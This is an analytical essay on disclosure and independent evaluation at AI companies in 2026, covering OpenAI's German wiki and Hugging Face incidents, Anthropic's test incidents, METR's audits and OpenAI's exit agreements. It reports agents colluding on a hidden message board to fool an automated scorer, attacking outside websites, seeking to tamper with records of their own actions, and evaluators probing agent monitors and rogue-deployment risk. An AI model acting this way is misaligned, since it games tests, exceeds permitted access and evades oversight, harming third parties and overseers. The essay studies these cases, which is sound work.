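On 4 September, nine days after the technical report, Reuters published another story about OpenAI's agents, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Seetharaman and Satter reported that a swarm of agents had turned a German website into a bulletin board for other agents, and that OpenAI officials had learned of this weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Outside researchers had spotted the activity in August. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that two researchers found 15,000 edits by searching the open web.

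SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's first reply, which was that it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not had the chance to review. This may have been literally true, since the researchers had not yet released their report. But OpenAI officials did not need the report to know that the incident had happened, and a reader of the reply could easily have concluded that the news had surprised the company. Such a selective reply falls short of Anderson's standard of honesty.

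By the next day, OpenAI had confirmed the wiki incident and promised to produce a framework within weeks for disclosing such events (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). Constantin adds that the EU code of practice, which OpenAI had signed, sets reporting deadlines but not for this kind of event. SB 53's reporting rule, which is limited to death or injury, probably did not cover it either. OpenAI therefore may not have broken any reporting rule when it chose to stay silent.

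None of the usual reasons for confidentiality explains that decision well. The agents' messages were on a public website, where any rival or attacker could already read them. OpenAI could have said that its agents had misused a website and left out how they reached it. A company might reasonably wait until it has finished investigating, but it can announce that an investigation has begun.

Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective had found several more sites where agents, seemingly OpenAI's, had acted without permission. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who said they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including the wiki of a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds were a handful of posts, and much of the material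 had no independent confirmation. The volunteers could read what the agents had posted but usually could not tell which company was running them. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German site, so the others are leads and do not yet count against its record.

Later in September the New York Times reported incidents involving an Australian Medicare site and the websites of US government agencies. Koch lists both among the attacks that became public after Hugging Face, and quotes a complaint that OpenAI was "refusing to tell" members of Congress about other incidents. Koch also quotes Sam Altman's answer to criticism of the delay: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

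Altman concedes the delay but describes it as a lack of speed. That description may fit an incident that OpenAI was still trying to understand, but it fits the German site poorly, because by the time Reuters published, officials had known for weeks and had told the public nothing. If Altman had given the date when OpenAI learned of each incident and the reason it waited, readers could tell a slow investigation from a decision to keep quiet.

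### What OpenAI's directors knew

A company may also keep facts from the people who are supposed to oversee it. If OpenAI's directors could not find out about safety reviews, any public reassurance that relied on their oversight was weaker than it looked. Evidence on this came from a lawsuit over a different question, whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its nonprofit mission. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competing company, filed the suit in 2024, and it went to trial in Oakland in April and May 2026. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* that the judge warned the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

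OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying that he "was not consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, a director at the time, later testified at the trial that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reports. Another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). McCauley also accused Altman of misleading others about whether a model called GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review, according to a Business Insider article quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*.

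The most specific accusation came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by the internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*). When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, Murati said no. She and McCauley may have been describing the same episode. If McCauley learned of it from Murati, her account adds little to Murati's, for the reason Goldman gives about people who repeat each other.

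Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, described how Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal review panel separate from the board of directors, had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell said that the model itself did not present a huge risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents as the technology became more powerful. The undisclosed fact therefore reflected poorly on OpenAI's procedures but suggested little danger to the public.

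David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, told the jury that a nonprofit's board could not accept a skipped review even if the model turned out to be safe. The argument is reasonable, because a company that skips reviews cannot know in advance which models are safe. But his opinion assumed facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove, so it adds no evidence that a review was skipped.

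Altman denied the central charge. "I was not trying to deceive the Board," he testified, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, and he attributed the trouble to misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) quotes him calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Zico Kolter, a computer scientist on OpenAI's board, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so his experience does not cover the events of 2022 and 2023.

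Some testimony from OpenAI's critics helped its case. Toner said that the safety of ChatGPT had not been the board's main worry when it dismissed Altman. Campbell, whom Musk's lawyers had called, thought that Musk's own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the verdict was about timing, it does not settle whether Altman misled anyone, and neither side can fairly cite it as a ruling on the testimony.

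The accusations and the denial were all made under oath. That makes them better evidence than an anonymous leak, because a witness who lies risks prosecution and faces questions from the other side's lawyers. But Toner and McCauley had reason to defend their decision to dismiss Altman, Murati now runs a rival company, and Altman's reputation and job were at stake. It seems reasonably safe to conclude that directors responsible for oversight did not trust the information they received. It is less certain whether Altman lied to Murati about a particular review.

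### Two disclosures by Anthropic

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, as Axios noted in August. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September and reviewed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The instructions for the tests described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

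Anthropic did not play down this bad news about the models. It judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The facts were worse than the public had known, but Anthropic reported them itself, which is evidence of its candour.

How much this matters is open to argument. Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement, when any AI company could expect questions about its own tests. The four incidents also leave out one from July, in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute ran and reported on that test, so the omission does not suggest that Anthropic was hiding anything. But a reader who took Anthropic's four as the full count of such incidents with its models would have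 been wrong.

Companies usually treat the amount of computing power used to train a model as a commercial secret, so outsiders estimate it. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. He added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were ahead of all others at the time, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

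An outsider can overestimate the computing power used to train a model by mistaking better methods for a bigger training run. The outsider might judge from the model's abilities that an ordinary developer would need 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match them. If the company's methods are four times as efficient as ordinary ones, the true figure is only 0.75 × 10²⁶.

In this case the withheld figure was smaller than people had assumed, which slightly eases the fear that Anthropic was training on a far larger scale than it admitted. It also suggests that computing power is a less reliable way to track dangerous models than some had hoped. If SB 53's way of counting gives the same totals, most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some of the most capable in the world, fall below the law's threshold for a frontier model.

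Kaplan's statement is also hard to check. It gives an upper limit for most of the models, and outsiders would need a figure for each one to see how far off their estimates were. Anthropic has something to gain from the claim, since strong results from less computing power make a company look efficient.

### Why the record is biased

A list like this one omits anything that is still secret. It also omits most of the harmless information that companies withheld, because hardly anyone leaks, sues over or reports on an unpublished test that went well. These two omissions bias the list in different ways.

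Suppose a company withholds 200 facts, of which 160 are harmless and 40 are damaging. Over the next few years, outsiders learn 5% of the harmless facts and 25% of the damaging ones, so the public record contains eight harmless facts and ten damaging ones. A reader who generalised from that record would think that about 56% of what the company withholds is damaging, when the true share is 20%. The reader would therefore think the company's secrecy more sinister than it is, while still not knowing about 30 of the 40 damaging facts.

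Something like the second error may apply to OpenAI. California's complaint mentions more than 80 losses of control during testing, far more than press reports describe. Many of the 80 may have been trivial, and the state may count differently from journalists, but the known incidents are evidently a minimum.

Incidents are much more likely to come to light when they leave traces outside the company. The agents on the German wiki posted on a publicly searchable site, and Hugging Face had its own staff and records. If agents had misbehaved only inside OpenAI's network, outsiders would have found nothing. The known cases are therefore skewed towards incidents that involved someone else's systems, and they provide little evidence about test results, which usually stay inside the company.

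When two groups search for the same thing separately, their results can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists use this method to count animals. If one group finds 12 websites, another finds 15, and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is

12 × 15 / 6 = 30.

The first group found six of the second group's 15 sites, or 40%, so its 12 sites are probably about 40% of the total, which would be about 30. The two groups have found 21 different sites between them, which leaves about nine undiscovered. The method assumes that each group's finds don't depend on the other's. If they share leads, or both look in the obvious places first, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Volunteers who discuss their finds in a chat group, as some of those searching for AI agents do, would have to keep separate lists before anyone could use this method.

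The record is also a poor basis for ranking companies. In 2026 OpenAI faced a lawsuit from a co-founder, a victim with its own investigators, demands for documents from several states, and volunteers searching for its agents. A company that attracted less attention could have a worse history but fewer problems on record. Anthropic's disclosures don't prove that it is generally more open, because outsiders don't know what else it could have disclosed.

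### What the record supports

Some conclusions hold despite these biases because they depend on one well-documented case, not on how often such cases occur. OpenAI learned that its agents had misused an outside website but told the public only after outsiders had done so. Readers can therefore no longer assume that OpenAI promptly announces every incident of this kind. Since September, the lack of an announcement has been only weak evidence that nothing else has happened, at least at OpenAI, and it will remain so until the company has kept to a disclosure policy for some time.

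OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack grew more damaging between July and the end of August, even though the company seems to have announced its involvement quickly. Early statements about accidents are often incomplete in any industry, because the investigation has barely started. A sensible reader treats them as provisional and checks the later report, especially for the date of the first warning.

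The record does not justify assuming that every withheld fact is alarming. Anthropic's training figures were lower than outsiders had guessed, and the model Microsoft deployed in India apparently posed no great risk. The record also contains no reliable rate at which companies hide bad results, which a calculation with Bayes' rule would require. It is only enough to rule out the most trusting assumptions about a company that has already kept an incident quiet.

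Companies could make their records easier to judge by publishing a dated statement that they know of no other incident of a given kind. A statement such as "As of 1 December, we know of no other case in which our agents entered an outside system without permission" would not reveal any methods or help attackers. Outsiders could not verify it when it was published, but a later discovery could prove it false, which is impossible if a company says nothing.

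| Case | What the company said | What it left out | How the rest came out | Compared with the public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July | Warnings in May, June and early July | OpenAI's own report on 26 August, under legal pressure | Worse |
| German website, spring 2026 | Nothing until September, then a confirmation | The whole incident, for weeks after officials learned of it | Outside researchers and Reuters | Worse |
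| Australian Medicare and US government sites | Altman said disclosure had not been as fast as OpenAI would have liked | The incidents themselves, until September | Press reports | Worse |
| Oversight of releases at OpenAI, 2022–23 | Altman denied trying to deceive the board | Details of what directors knew and which reviews OpenAI skipped | Sworn testimony in 2026, with no ruling on its truth | Worse on procedure, mild on actual danger |
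| Anthropic's four test incidents | Anthropic described them and called the behaviour misaligned | Unknown | Anthropic itself, from 30 July to 9 September | Worse about the models, better about the company's candour |
| Computing power behind Claude models | Little, until December 2026 | Training totals | Anthropic itself, on 4 December | Lower than outsiders had estimated, with mixed implications for safety |

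## Relying on outside evaluators bound by confidentiality terms

Accidents and lawsuits expose withheld evidence slowly and unevenly. A company can have its claims checked earlier by letting an outside evaluator read the confidential evidence and publish a conclusion. In return, the evaluator usually lets the company remove non-public information before publication. The public gets the judgment of someone who has seen the evidence, but has to trust that the evaluator is competent and that the terms of access did not distort the result.

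Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands. In October 2026 it announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

The public used to learn much less from these arrangements. In a statement reposted as *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It did its early work on those models under NDA, with no right or duty to disclose its findings. The public therefore could not have inferred from METR's silence that it had found nothing alarming.

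METR has since obtained better terms. Under the policy it published in October 2026, a company still decides what to redact, but METR keeps the right to disclose whether the company redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

METR has practical reasons for accepting redactions. The *Frontier Risk Report* explains that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with the companies. METR generally has no legal right to enter a company and read its files, so a company that disliked its terms could choose a more accommodating evaluator or none at all. Companies also take a risk when they share their secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only certain staff may see. Even so, METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026.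 Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Access is a more obvious problem for METR than money. METR takes no payment from companies for these assessments. It relies mainly on donations, which it refuses from employees of frontier AI companies, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it cannot do this work without the companies' cooperation, and a company that resents one report can decline to take part in the next.

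### What to look for in an evaluator's report

A reader who cannot see the evidence can still find out a good deal about the conditions under which an evaluator worked. Seven questions cover most of it:

1. Which subjects, dates and models did the evaluator examine, and who chose them?
2. How many people did the work, and for how long?
3. What could they see, and could they run the models themselves?
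4. Who could redact the report?
5. Are readers told about the redactions, and whether the conclusions depend on them?
6. Who paid, and what did the company supply free of charge?
7. Could the evaluator publish a disagreement with the company, and has it ever done so?

Three assessments from 2026 gave quite different answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, covered four companies, and METR's November study covered only Anthropic.

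| | Hugging Face investigation | Frontier Risk Report | Anthropic study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agents' behaviour, mostly on 7–13 July | Risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
| Time | Three researchers, six days on site | A pilot exercise that began in February | About 2.5 full-time staff over eleven weeks |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts and conversations with staff, but not the main model | The companies' most capable internal models, and private information about their use | Internal data and about 15 interviews with staff |
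| Company's power over the text | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Companies could seek redactions, and METR set a high bar for contesting them | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| Effect on the evidence | Nothing important removed, except where the text notes it | Nothing important removed, except where the text notes it | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

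### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation embarrassed OpenAI despite the company's power to redact. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks they could not complete as intended, so they worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. At least a fifth of the agents studied expressed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions.

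The investigation's scope limited it more than the redactions did. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the full account, explains that OpenAI set the period to be investigated as 7 to 13 July. That period left out the message boards that agents had used since May and their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned remedies.

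Readers cannot learn of this kind of limit from a redaction statement. If the evaluators never examined whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, OpenAI had no findings about them to redact. The statement that OpenAI had redacted nothing else of importance could then be true even though the evaluators had not examined the matters that most concern the public. In this case readers could discover the limits because OpenAI had agreed at the outset that the evaluators could describe the scope and terms of their work.

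OpenAI also influenced the text in a milder way, by giving feedback that went beyond redactions. In response, the investigators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Factual corrections from someone who knows the subject may be welcome, but changes of emphasis are harder to judge from outside because readers can't compare the drafts.

The investigators could not run the main model involved in the attack, an internal one that OpenAI had not released. The publicly known GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the attack, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Without the model, the investigators could not change the instructions or remove the impossible tasks to see whether the agents still cheated, so they had to infer the causes of the attack from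 transcripts.

Readers raised several of these points in comments on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong, an online forum whose members include many AI researchers. One commenter objected to calling the work independent, because OpenAI could redact the text, stop providing free computing, or refuse access after the next incident. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American transport accidents. Others pointed out that OpenAI had first allowed only two days on site, although it then invited the investigators back twice.

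The commenters also noticed how much the investigators had relied on OpenAI's technology. Three people could not read 70,000 messages and 1,300 long transcripts in six days, so they used AI to analyse them. OpenAI paid for the computing, which would have cost a customer about $400,000. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did much of the analysis. In one case an analysis agent described another agent's deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious, and a second agent suggested that the first had overstated the problem. The investigators disclosed this themselves and found no sign that either had done it deliberately.

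The commenters' complaint about independence is strongest for the questions that OpenAI excluded. It is weaker for the agents' behaviour, because the investigators published long quotations and detailed counts that a company bent on suppressing bad news would probably have had little reason to approve. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators' analysis ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's report, published the same day, ran to 37. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and it was not their job to confirm its claims, so their analysis does not verify them.

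### Four companies in one exercise

For the Frontier Risk Report, which was broader, METR studied the abilities and alignment of the companies' most advanced models, along with the systems that monitor them. The main conclusion was unflattering to all four companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises it as a finding that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates autonomously without people's knowledge.

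The companies did not have to approve the final text. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date and told them explicitly that it was notifying them rather than asking permission. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. This is better for readers than requiring the companies' approval.

To get the companies to take part, METR also offered a "silent exit option", which apparently let a company withdraw without METR announcing it. The option makes it easier for a nervous company to join, but it can also make the published sample look better than the industry as a whole. If five companies joined an exercise like this and the one with the weakest monitoring left, the public would read about four companies and have no reason to wonder about the fifth. There is no evidence that this happened, though the option is designed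 to keep such a withdrawal from becoming public.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Most careful writers would drop such a claim, but readers would still want to know whether METR was as strict with doubtful praise. If an evaluator removes only weak criticisms, its report will be somewhat too favorable overall, even if every sentence is accurate. METR deserves credit for disclosing these choices, since outsiders could not have detected them.

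Without comparisons, a customer or regulator who learns that monitoring is weak at one or more of the four companies cannot tell which to press for improvements. But a company that expected to rank low in public might never have joined. METR called the exercise a pilot, and omitting comparisons seems defensible in a pilot. It would be harder to defend if governments began to rely on such reports when deciding what to allow.

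### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic examined a single company in more depth. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

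The main public evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure arose either because the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

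METR concluded overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though this conclusion applied only to well-specified tasks. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the increase, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. If the share was 80%, the pace without AI would have been only about 1.2 times its earlier level. If it was 50%, the pace would have been 1.5 times that level.

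News coverage dropped some of the qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because AI may improve quickly at tasks with a clear right answer and more slowly at deciding which research is worth doing.

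The redactions affected some conclusions much more than others. Readers can see the estimates from the index, with their ranges, and judge whether progress has accelerated. They have much less evidence about whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. The public therefore largely has to trust METR on what may be the study's most important conclusion. That is harder to do because METR described both its own researchers and Anthropic's as significantly uncertain about the redacted evidence.

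METR's access exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

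The public statement was consistent with the private estimate but still misleading, because a reader told "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. The public learned this only because an outsider had read both versions and Anthropic allowed them to describe the difference. Evaluators can't be expected to catch every such case, but this one is good evidence that the arrangement can work.

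METR has also disagreed with Anthropic openly. Anthropic's February Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. In a review published in May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative response. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

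METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, for its own reasons, including its test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. This qualified agreement is more useful to the public than simple agreement, because it tells readers that the conclusion was probably right, that the company's argument for it was poor, and that METR is prepared to say so about a company it depends on for access. METR's criticism also makes its later agreement with Anthropic more credible.

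### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

The Anthropic study soon led to a dispute about who else should see the redacted material. On 18 November the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which listed gaps in regulation, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of legal powers to access models. Nine days later the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic. According to Faisal's *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (2026), Byrne gave the company until 4 December to supply the full text or justify each redaction.

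Anthropic refused in a reply on the day of the deadline. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious, but could not provide the redacted information because it was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White conceded the main objection: "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." White gave one general reason for all the redactions and did not go through them individually.

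Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request, for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that it could still be shown in confidence to a committee with a duty of scrutiny. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

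Byrne's second request is harder to refuse than the first. The material could accelerate rivals only if they read it, and a confidential copy need not reach them. Anthropic could reply that committees sometimes leak, and that it would have less recourse against a committee than against an evaluator bound by contract. That might justify offering a supervised reading room or a briefing from METR instead of emailing a copy, but it would not easily justify giving elected representatives no more than the public gets. Mowshowitz has suggested that the US Congress obtain the full text by subpoena, which would not require the company's consent.

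Keeping evidence from rivals can also harm safety. Cotra writes that companies find it legally and socially difficult to share detailed information in private, so they learn about one another's safety work mainly from what each publishes. A redaction that slows a competitor's research may therefore slow its safety work too. The size of this effect depends on the material, and Anthropic may be right that the evidence in METR's study would have helped competitors build stronger models far more than safer ones.

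### More evaluators, and the White House Accord

Companies have begun to promise more of this kind of scrutiny. Those that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026, including Anthropic, pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI reached agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users and developers; Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings; and Transluce, which builds tools for examining how models behave.

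A pledge to work with evaluators could mean six days with a restricted list of questions or eleven weeks with internal data, so the seven questions above apply to each piece of work done under such an agreement. Independence also needs checking case by case. Anthropic's own standard is that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's refusal of payment fits that standard better than its need for access does. Accenture is a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, so readers would want to know how much of its income is tied to the products of the company it is evaluating.

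Having four evaluators can make a reassurance much stronger, or hardly stronger at all. It depends on whether all of them can publish what they find. Take the evaluator in the earlier example, who would agree with the company 90% of the time if the risk is low and 30% of the time if it is not. Suppose four such evaluators work separately, and all four publish their agreement. Their combined evidence favours low risk by a factor of

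(0.9 / 0.3)⁴ = 81,

which takes a reader from even odds to about 99%. Now suppose that the company can stop publication, and that the public learns only that at least one of the four agreed. The chance of that is 1 − 0.1⁴, or almost 100%, if the risk is low, and 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, if it is not. The factor falls to about 1.3, and the reader's confidence rises only from 50% to 57%.

Real evaluators would do less well than 81 even with full freedom to publish, because they are not fully independent of one another. If a company gives all four the same misleading selection of data, they will probably make the same mistake. A company that wants its evaluators' agreement to be convincing should let them choose different things to examine, and should announce each evaluation when it begins so that the public will notice if no report appears.

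### The FrontierMath contract

One case shows why readers should ask who funds an evaluator, even an honest one. The research group Epoch AI had commissioned hundreds of very difficult mathematics problems from specialists for a test called FrontierMath. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved around 2%.

OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to many of the problems and solutions. Its contract barred Epoch from disclosing this role until about the time of the o3 announcement. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper, but many people, including some of the mathematicians who had written the problems, learned of it only in January 2025. Epoch admitted that it should have insisted on the right to be open with its contributors. It said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the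 problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set to check the results.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but it was a different version from the one that got the earlier score, it used less computing power, and the set of problems had been revised. The secrecy still did harm, because for several weeks people treated the earlier score as the result of an outside test without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and seen much of it. A company gives up very little by agreeing to a clause that lets an evaluator disclose its funding and terms from the start, and OpenAI did allow the Hugging Face investigators to describe theirs.

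### How much assurance these cases give

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels that can be used to compare such arrangements. It proposes the first level, an audit of limited duration, as a baseline for frontier companies and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

By that standard, the Hugging Face investigation belongs at the bottom of the scale or just below it. It was short, OpenAI set its limits, and it examined an incident without testing any of OpenAI's safety claims. The Frontier Risk Report fits the first level better, because METR used the companies' internal models and assessed a risk of its own choosing. The Anthropic study is closer to the second, because it involved months of work, interviews and a wide range of internal data. OpenAI's four new agreements could lead to work at either level,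 depending on what the evaluators can see and publish.

Nothing so far approaches the upper two levels, which require an auditor to detect when a company is lying. After its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, METR acknowledged that it had taken many of the company's statements on good faith, and that its methods would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review. Some newer work relies less on good faith because evaluators test a company's safeguards themselves. In the autumn of 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and found several new weaknesses.

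The levels measure how confident the evaluator can be, which may be very different from how much the public can check. Cotra thinks outside scientists will generally have to trust that an evaluator is not lying about what it saw, but should not have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions, because it should publish enough evidence for them to reach their own. She thinks the Hugging Face report came fairly close to this, although it omitted the investigators' code and the prompts they gave to their AI analysts. This standard reverses the ranking of the two studies. The investigators in the six-day study saw relatively little but published most of it, while METR saw much more in its eleven-week study, most of which Anthropic has kept private.

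## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Former employees' accounts can be some of the best evidence the public gets about a company, because they have seen it for years, compared with a few days or weeks for outside evaluators, and no longer depend on it for a job. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised never to disparage the company or reveal the agreement.

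The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the practice in two articles for Vox. The first, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), appeared on 17 May, the week Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from leading the team that worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", but soon added that he feared OpenAI had moved away from a culture of safety. Most other former employees stayed silent, bound by an agreement that Piper had seen. Her second article, on 22 May, reproduced key documents, so readers can check much of what follows.

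### How the agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in *units*, a kind of share in its profits. Employees held the units through companies named Aestas, which OpenAI controlled. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set an ordinary vesting schedule, with a quarter of the units earned after one year and the rest in equal monthly instalments over the next three. Someone with a grant of 4,800 units who left after 30 months would have earned 3,000 and lost the other 1,800, as is normal for unvested equity when people leave a start-up.

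Unusually, under the Aestas agreement, a departing employee's vested units fell to zero unless they signed "a general release of claims" within 60 days. Such a release is usually a promise not to sue over anything that has already happened, so a new employee who read this line carefully could have expected nothing more. But the release also had to be in a form acceptable to the company, and OpenAI wrote the form.

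The document it gave leavers, OpenAI's *General Release* (2024), went well beyond lawsuits:

- The employee could not make disparaging statements about OpenAI "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise had no end date. The text listed disparaging and defamatory statements separately, so it could cover criticism that was true.
- The employee had to keep the terms secret "now and forever", except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family. If a parent or spouse passed them on, the employee was liable.
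- If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal costs.
- In return, the employee kept the units that had already vested. The document offered nothing else.

The employee also had little time to decide. The Aestas agreement allowed 60 days, but the release became void if the employee did not sign within seven. Piper found this seven-day deadline in two of the cases she reviewed. When one person asked for another week, an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was warned that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity".

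Employees who kept their units might still be unable to sell them. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell on a stock exchange and had to wait for a *tender offer*, in which the company lets holders sell to approved buyers. The Aestas agreement let OpenAI decide who could take part. One former employee refused the first version of the release and hired a lawyer. According to Vox, OpenAI then stopped saying that it could cancel his units and told him instead that he would be ineligible for future tender offers unless he signed. He would still have owned the equity, but might have waited years to sell it.

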